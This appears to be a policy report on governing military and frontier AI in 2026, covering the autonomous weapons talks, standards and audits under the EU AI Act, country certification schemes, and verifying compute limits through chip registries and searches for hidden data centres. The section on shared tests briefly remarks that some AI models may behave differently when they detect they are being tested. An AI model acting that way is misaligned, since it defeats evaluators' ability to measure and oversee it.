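The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to what their chair told a United Nations committee. The Review Conference in November then had to decide what they should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

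On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower count, and some of those 98 were only open to the idea.

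Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that supporters of a treaty then gave up one demand after another. By Friday, the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It then became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

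At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called on members to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but Jurist describes the same outcome.

Under the final mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The members will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

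The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry had a reason to be generous, since a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, but its view has some merit. The group previously had to collect elements that an instrument might contain, and now it has to produce the instrument. The United States and Russia also accepted a mandate that leaves a binding protocol possible.

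The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". The campaign group Reaching Critical Will had made a similar criticism in 2023, arguing that after ten years of talks, only a mandate to negotiate binding rules would be meaningful progress.

The critics have the stronger case. The word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, the new mandate does not require any ban, and the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty can refuse again in 2028. The talks are still at the policy design stage. The Swiss reading will look stronger if the group produces an exact text, because other governments could adopt it elsewhere even if Russia blocks it in Geneva.

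### How one country can block a consensus forum

Consensus in the CCW means that no member formally objects, so each member in effect has a veto. A member can use it on the agenda, any phrase in a mandate, the draft or the final decision, so a single opponent can block a treaty at any of these points.

A government that opposes new rules is satisfied if the talks produce nothing, so it can wait. Supporters want an agreement before the meeting ends, and as time runs out they may accept a weak text rather than leave with none. The opponent can then start from that weaker text in the next round of talks.

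Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the CCW's 128 members could have adopted a mandate, and the campaign's 98 countries would probably have been enough. Russia would not have been forced to accept a treaty, since CCW protocols bind only states that agree to join them. The consensus rule therefore lets one country stop others from using this forum to make rules for themselves. A country might want to do so because a treaty it never joined could still damage its reputation or make its allies and suppliers less willing to help it.

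Consensus does make military powers more willing to join a forum, because they cannot be outvoted, and more likely to follow the rules, because they helped write them. The ban on blinding lasers came out of the same system. But consensus produces a rule only when the main powers want one, or at least don't mind one, and the United States and Russia both resist a rule on autonomous weapons.

### Treaties made outside a blocked forum

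Governments can negotiate outside the CCW, as they have done twice for weapons it covers. In 1996 its members agreed on limits for anti-personnel mines that many governments considered too weak. Canada then invited countries that wanted a complete ban to negotiate a treaty among themselves, and they signed it in December 1997.

The CCW's next Review Conferences had similar problems. According to a UN record, an Austrian diplomat complained at the 2006 conference that five years of intensive work on other kinds of mines had ended without a protocol. The same conference failed to agree on talks to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate negotiations, and governments adopted a ban in May 2008.

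Both treaties were negotiated quickly because countries that opposed a ban could not block it. Members of the land mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaties also changed some behaviour in countries that had not joined. In the United States, the last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it clearer that a ban is harder to keep when a hostile neighbour has not accepted it. Russia, which had joined neither treaty, used both weapons, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the land mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

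This problem could be worse for autonomous weapons. Armies often jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can choose its own target keeps working without it. A country that gave up such drones while its enemy kept them might lose battles. Most countries that joined the land mine ban in the 1990s did not expect the ban to put them at such a disadvantage.

States could also take an autonomous weapons treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the disarmament conference in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty still needs India's ratification to take effect. An autonomous weapons treaty could avoid this problem by requiring a certain number of ratifications without specifying which countries must ratify, though it might then take effect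 without any of the leading producers of these weapons.

Such a treaty could still help by giving exporters a common rule, stopping some countries from buying the weapons, and making it harder for others to justify using them later. It would do much less to reassure countries that fear an attack by the United States, Russia or China. The great powers may prefer to deal with each other directly, as Trump and Xi did in their statement on human control of military AI.

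### How could anyone verify limits on autonomy?

The talks have given little attention to verification, which would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles or test a barrel for nerve agent, but autonomy is often a software setting, so the same drone can be switched between waiting for an operator's approval and attacking without it. Few armies would let inspectors read the code, and those that did could install a different version after the inspection.

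National legal reviews of new weapons are a form of oversight. Other governments rarely see them, so they do not solve this problem.

Battlefield evidence is also ambiguous. If a drone hits a moving vehicle after losing its radio link, software probably guided the last part of the flight, but an operator may have chosen the vehicle before the link failed. A powerful chip in the wreckage would show that the drone could run targeting software, but not whether the software had selected the target. With land mines, by contrast, the weapon itself is the violation, and it can stay in the ground for decades.

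In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check, after an attack, whether a human had controlled the weapon. The weapon system would record the sensor data the operator saw and the command they gave. The army would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a "hash" of it, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code. If another government later questioned the attack, inspectors could ask for the original record and check that it produced the same code.

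This would make it hard to change a record afterwards, but it would not stop an army from leaving an attack out of the system or creating false data at the time. It also would not show that the operator had exercised real judgement. An operator who approved a target every 20 seconds would still produce a valid record each time.

Negotiators could instead limit features that outsiders can see, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile silos. For example, a treaty could restrict how long an autonomous drone can fly. Inspectors could measure the battery or fuel tank of a few drones chosen at random, without seeing any software. A drone that flies at 100 km an hour for 20 minutes can travel about 33 km, so its commander can better predict what it might encounter. But an army could fit larger batteries once a war began, and the limit would still permit short flights in which software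 alone decided whom to kill.

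## Technical standards and national oversight of AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have agreed on few binding international rules for AI, but some now supervise AI companies at home. The European Union can fine the developer of a frontier model or take the model off the market, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. Supervisors need requirements specific enough for an assessor to check, which technical standards can provide.

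### From a principle to an audit finding

Under the OECD principles, developers should manage risks systematically throughout an AI system's life. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could call almost any precaution "risk management", so an outsider could not tell whether it had followed the principle.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, breaks the principle into tasks that leave records. A comparison by NIST, the American standards agency, lists the relevant clauses. Under clause 6.1.2, the company plans how to assess risks, and under clause 6.1.3, how to treat them. Under clauses 8.2 to 8.4, it carries out the treatment and the assessments, including one of the system's impact.

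A company that wants an ISO 42001 certificate hires an auditor, who works in two stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes the first as a check of whether the company is ready, focusing particularly on the design of its procedures. In the second, the auditor checks whether staff follow those procedures.

Suppose the hiring company's procedure requires a new risk assessment before every major update. The company released version 3 in March, but the latest assessment on file covers version 2. The auditor records a "nonconformity" against clause 8.2. The company must then do the missing assessment, find out why nobody did it and show that it has fixed the cause.

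Two auditors would probably agree on that finding, but it shows only that the company broke its own procedure. A company with perfect records could still sell an unfair hiring tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that companies use their risk assessments to help decide which of the standard's controls to adopt, so a company that underestimates its risks may adopt too few.

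Companies also pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for auditing firms, and national accreditation bodies check that the firms follow those rules. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, allows an auditing firm to teach a public course on AI management but not to sell risk management services to the companies it certifies.

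The EU's AI Act regulates the product as well as the company's procedures. It classes hiring tools as "high-risk", and Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a risk management standard for such systems. Their draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the company to look for foreseeable misuse, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, test the system and reduce the risks. The company must also set objective criteria for the risk it will accept, but the draft does not set an acceptable level.

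Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 80 of every 1,000 qualified women and 50 of every 1,000 qualified men, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the company had set its own limit at 2 points, an assessor could object to the tool's release, but a rival with a limit of 5 points could release the same tool. The assessor could ask for evidence to justify the 5, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

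### Late standards and the AI Act's new dates

Companies do not have to follow European standards. But once the European Commission has listed a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. This presumption makes conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product complies with the law, much easier. Companies carry out that assessment themselves for most of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list.

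The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They then allowed drafters to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. Any comments from the consultation would go into the next version of the standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. This saves time, but a standard could be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

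The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that it "changes everything". The other standards were still unfinished a week later. Drafters had completed a version of the risk management standard in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but the German consultation on it ran until November 11, 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

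The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed the start of the rules for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation cites late standards and late national authorities as reasons for the change. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member countries had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

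Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time, because the rules for high-risk systems were too demanding from the start. Job applicants could complain of losing 16 months of protection. Either way, the EU had tied its timetable to committees that faced no penalty for finishing late.

### Why trade law favours international standards

Standards from ISO, which published ISO/IEC 42001 jointly with the IEC, are voluntary, but world trade rules give them some legal force. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. If the regulation follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary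 obstacle to trade.

Peru used this agreement to challenge an EU rule that allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let sellers of other species use names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's appeals body found that the EU should have based its rule on that standard, and the EU changed the rule.

A country that wrote its own risk management rules for imported medical AI could face a similar complaint. An ISO standard can therefore influence countries that have signed no AI treaty. European standards lack this status because an international standard must come from a body open to every WTO member.

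There are large gaps in this protection. The agreement covers goods, but customers use most frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. Governments can also invoke national security. And the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

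### The EU AI Office

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Developers can follow a code of practice from July 2025, but doing so does not give them the presumption of compliance. Developers of hiring software will therefore eventually have a firmer legal basis for showing compliance than developers of frontier models.

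The Commission has started to make the code easier to check. One of the code's commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It then turns the commitment into a detailed checklist, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does with the OECD principle.

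The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

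The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

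This is real oversight, because the office has legal powers and companies have to answer its questions. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

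### American state laws and federal access

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation, which a company of that size could easily afford.

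Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need agreed criteria by then, or two of them could examine the same company and reach different conclusions.

The federal government relies on early access to models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing, even though the order disclaims any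 licence requirement.

In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Other governments therefore cannot tell how demanding a test companies face.

### Shared reports and shared tests

The G7's Hiroshima process, named after the host city of its 2023 summit, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks and handle incidents. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes their answers so that readers can compare them, but does not check whether they are true.

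Government AI safety institutes have tested models together. Their international network was formed in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, found that small differences in how teams set up a test could change the result. A later exercise tried to get harmful answers from two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

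The institutes could run these tests independently because anyone can download the models. For models that companies keep private, a government with only its own institute's results would have to trust another country's institute.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who checks | What another state can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and code | Developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office | Published summaries and enforcement decisions, but few confidential details |
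| Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | Nobody | The companies' own answers |
| Institutes' joint tests | The participating institutes | The institutes, on the same models | Methods and results, which it can often repeat |
| California | Large frontier developers | State officials | Published frameworks and general information on incidents |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | State officials | Published frameworks |
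| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors | Possibly audit results, depending on what becomes public |
| US pre-release access | Companies with top models | Federal agencies | Almost nothing |

Only the joint tests let a foreign government produce its own evidence, and they cover a handful of models. Under the other arrangements, it must trust the regulator, the auditor or the company.

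### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that adopted and enforced them. This approach is jurisdictional certification because the organisation would assess each country's regulatory system and leave oversight of companies to national regulators.

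A certified country might have to license the training of models above a certain size, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. The training threshold would need regular revision, because if a better algorithm made training ten times as efficient, a company could build an equally capable model with 10²³ operations and need no licence.

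Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation could require countries to impose these restrictions in order to be certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a violator, but under this rule the penalty would apply unless they acted together to prevent it. However, if one large market left, others might drop the restrictions too.

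Leaving company inspections to national regulators also keeps companies' secrets, such as valuable algorithms, away from international inspectors. Trager and colleagues expect the leading states to run their own inspections, while smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

The organisation would still need some of those secrets to write good standards. A leading state could recommend a rule without explaining it, as intelligence agencies sometimes give the IAEA information without revealing their sources. Other countries would then have less reason to accept the rule. The scheme also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so a government could be certified while running a dangerous project of its own.

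### What aviation and finance audits have achieved

The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members. Its auditors examine whether a country's aviation authority can license pilots, certify airlines and correct safety problems. ICAO publishes the results but leaves it to national authorities to ground planes. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's regulator is inadequate.

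ICAO audited Thailand in early 2015 and issued a public warning that June because the country's aviation authority had not certified its airlines properly. Thailand reorganised the authority and checked the airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The United States, which made its own assessment, downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December 2015 and did not restore the top rating until 2025.

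Some countries need help more than pressure. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan fixed the problem, though the EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years afterwards. The average score of ICAO members for implementing its safety oversight requirements rose from just over 60 percent in the early 2010s to just under 70 percent a decade later.

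The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, uses peer review. Officials from other countries assess a government's laws and score it on 11 practical outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. By October 2022 the FATF had publicly identified 98 countries and territories, and 72 of them had made the required reforms and come off the lists.

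The organisation that issues the lists cannot impose fines, but the lists work partly because investors read them. Kida and Paetzold, in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

But governments have improved their anti-money-laundering laws much faster than their results. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Nearly all countries still scored low or moderate on how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. An AI certifier that looked only at statutes would miss a similar gap between law and practice.

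### Who writes the standards, and can anyone test against them?

Companies have more money and specialists for standards committees than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Draft standards can also cost money to read. The German edition of the draft risk management standard costs at least €173.40, which a small charity might have to pay before it could decide what to object to.

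Other groups also help write standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission must also approve a standard before it gains legal effect. These checks make it harder for companies to get an obviously bad rule into a standard, but they are less effective when a standard lacks a limit because nobody proposed it. Standards committees could pay for independent experts, and Kerry and colleagues want the committees to include more participants from poorer countries.

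Weak tests are harder to fix than unbalanced committees. A standard can require a company to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but a low score may mean either that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough. Trager and colleagues argue that some useful tests, such as those for bias or for whether a model gives instructions for terrorist attacks, need little secret knowledge. Governments could standardise these first and require better record-keeping for the rest.

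The joint exercises could give negotiators tested methods, as the seismologists' trials did for the nuclear test ban. Unlike seismic waves, though, some AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Certificates that miss the danger

A certificate can also mislead people about a product's safety. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality management system. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. The EU later required certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits.

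AI auditors could use the same remedy, and could also test the product themselves instead of relying on the company's files. A body that certifies countries could score results separately from laws, as the FATF does, but it would probably still miss some failures. The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing, and other countries had relied on the regulator's approval.

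### If the leading state refuses certification

Any scheme for certifying countries needs the United States more than any other member, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Trager and colleagues offer some inducements. The leading AI countries could have reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the IAEA, and international inspectors would not have to enter American laboratories. These inducements address worries about secrecy better than they address the objection to letting an international body set rules at all.

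The threat of lost trade is also weaker against the United States. Thailand needed access to foreign airports, but a country that banned uncertified American AI would lose many of the best models and might damage its own companies. The ban would also be hard to enforce, harder than turning away planes at an airport, because customs officers cannot see which AI model helped design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

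A few allied regulators could probably begin without waiting for every country, by recognising each other's audits and inviting others to join. The EU has already shown that a large market can regulate foreign companies on its own, since the AI Act applies to American developers that sell there. Shared audits would give these regulators better evidence about models on sale in their markets, but little about models that American companies train and use only in the United States.

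The FATF's experience suggests that a leading state may accept assessment and still ignore part of it. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting their owners. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey list.

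## Declaring AI chips and finding undeclared ones

Even if an international body certified each country's AI regulator, other governments would still depend on what that regulator told them. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that one government could gather about another's AI work. Most of their proposals start with chips, because the other ingredients of AI are harder to trace. An algorithm fits on a small drive, and electricity has many other uses. An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and thousands of them together need a building with a great deal of power and cooling.

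Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with several bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips.

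### Four tasks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job of checking an AI agreement into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that:

- declared computing work happened as described
- that work followed the rules
- declared sites did no large undeclared work
- nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time, the whole system would have about a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheat.

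The same paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which is a set of methods that could cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep a signed record of what they run | Skilled attackers can probably defeat the features in existing chips |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
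| Sensors such as power meters | Analysts compare the readings with the declared work | Readings are imprecise, and some of the methods do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

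The layers that Baker and colleagues call largely independent are less so when the task is to find hidden chips. Inspectors can't use a power meter to monitor a building they don't know about, so the two layers that rely on attached devices also need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory. Chips that stop working without a current licence could make a secret data centre useless, but the lock has to be built in first. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

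The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could start with them. Satellite images do not count as a layer in this scheme, because a determined state could get around them.

### How large is a forbidden training run?

A state's chances of hiding its chips depend on how many it needs. Of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, one would ban them above 10²⁵, and one above 10²⁴. A simple formula converts these limits into hardware:

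chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁷ operations lasting that long therefore needs about 290,000 chips. If each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kW, the site needs about 400 MW.

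| Training run | Chips | Power | Could a state hide it at one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 400 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Possibly, with a serious effort |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Almost certainly |

The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that outsiders can find most sites above 10,000 H100s, or about 10 MW, if nobody is hiding them. They think a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its operator actively concealed it.

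A developer breaking the agreement could train for a year instead of 100 days, which would cut the largest run to about 79,000 chips and 110 MW. Better algorithms would help it more. If they made training 100 times as efficient, the developer could get the capability of a 10²⁷-operation run from 10²⁵ operations, and the site would shrink from 400 MW to 4 MW. That gain would take between six and seven years if the computing needed for a given capability halved every year. An agreement could lower its limit to keep up, but its inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites.

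A state could also split the training run across many sites. Companies prefer to train a model in one large data centre because the chips must constantly exchange data, but methods for training across distant sites are improving. A hundred sites with 2,900 chips each could together carry out the 10²⁷ run, and each would draw only 4 MW. The state would still need 290,000 chips, and anyone with a complete list of chips would find them unaccounted for. This is one of Scher and Thiergart's main reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings.

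### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology way to keep track of AI chips with existing equipment. Each country declares where its AI chips are, and a registry records every chip's identity, owner and location. Owners update the registry when they sell a chip. Inspectors visit the data centres and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Between visits, cameras watch the chips and guards control the exits. Governments could make this easier by moving AI chips into a few large data centres, even if many companies still owned and used them.

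Random checks work well here. Suppose a country lists a million chips and has secretly moved 2,900 of them, enough for the 10²⁵ run. If inspectors look for 800 serial numbers chosen at random from the list, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If 290,000 chips were missing, checking seven would give them about the same chance.

The calculation assumes that a cheater cannot fill the gap with a dummy or a relabelled chip. Inspectors could guard against this by checking the chip's identity with a secret key stored inside it. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from the most capable governments. An owner could also report working chips as scrap, so Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture until someone verifiably destroys them.

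Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. However, someone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could put it in a decoy and use the real chip elsewhere.

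Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips secure enough for this are at least two years away, and that new chips would then need more than a year to make up most of the world's supply. A separate tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and a year to produce and install. Inspectors could start counting chips much sooner, but governments would have to let them in.

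### Which nuclear methods carry over?

Counting chips resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Krawec examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each in AI hardware and in model development. Krawec also judged how complex each tool would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

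Krawec's feasibility ratings ranged from high to low. A public database of news, company announcements and research papers was rated high because independent researchers could build it without permission. The IAEA's version gathers new material twice a day, and analysts then check it by hand. Voluntary reporting was rated medium because AI companies already publish some information about their models but could stop at any time. A complete list of the hardware in each data centre was rated low because no international body has the power to demand one.

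Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, rate a chip registry highly and think it could be ready in less than a year. The two assessments are compatible because Scher and Thiergart assume that the leading governments strongly want an agreement, while Krawec considers what could happen without one.

The IAEA's methods for counting and watching objects should carry over best to AI chips. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder, because inspectors can count them one by one and their count should match the records exactly.

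Other nuclear methods do not carry over, because chips give off no radiation and data centres leave nothing like the particles that can reveal secret uranium enrichment. Accounting also fails for the models themselves, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. An agreement that controlled chips perfectly could still fail to stop someone from running a stolen model on a small number of unregistered machines.

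### Searching for hidden data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much access the suspected state must grant. Satellites need none. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need permission to fly over, and power records usually require help from the electricity company.

Analysts searching satellite images for data centres mostly look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket,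 and a 100 kW site fits entirely inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes largely from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites. But the test did not include sites that owners had tried to disguise, so it may overstate how easy detection is.

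Data centres use power steadily, day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, so electricity records alone may not identify them. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the US, some as large as 500 MW, which is more than the 10²⁷ run would need. An operator could therefore disguise a secret AI site as a mine. Inspectors could challenge the disguise, because the operator of a real mine can quickly prove its work from the results it produces.

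In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered an extreme way for a state to hide a large site, by placing 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. Together the pods would need 150 to 200 MW. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat too thinly for satellites to notice. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the pods, probably inside the state's territorial waters, and the pods' electrical hum would resemble that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

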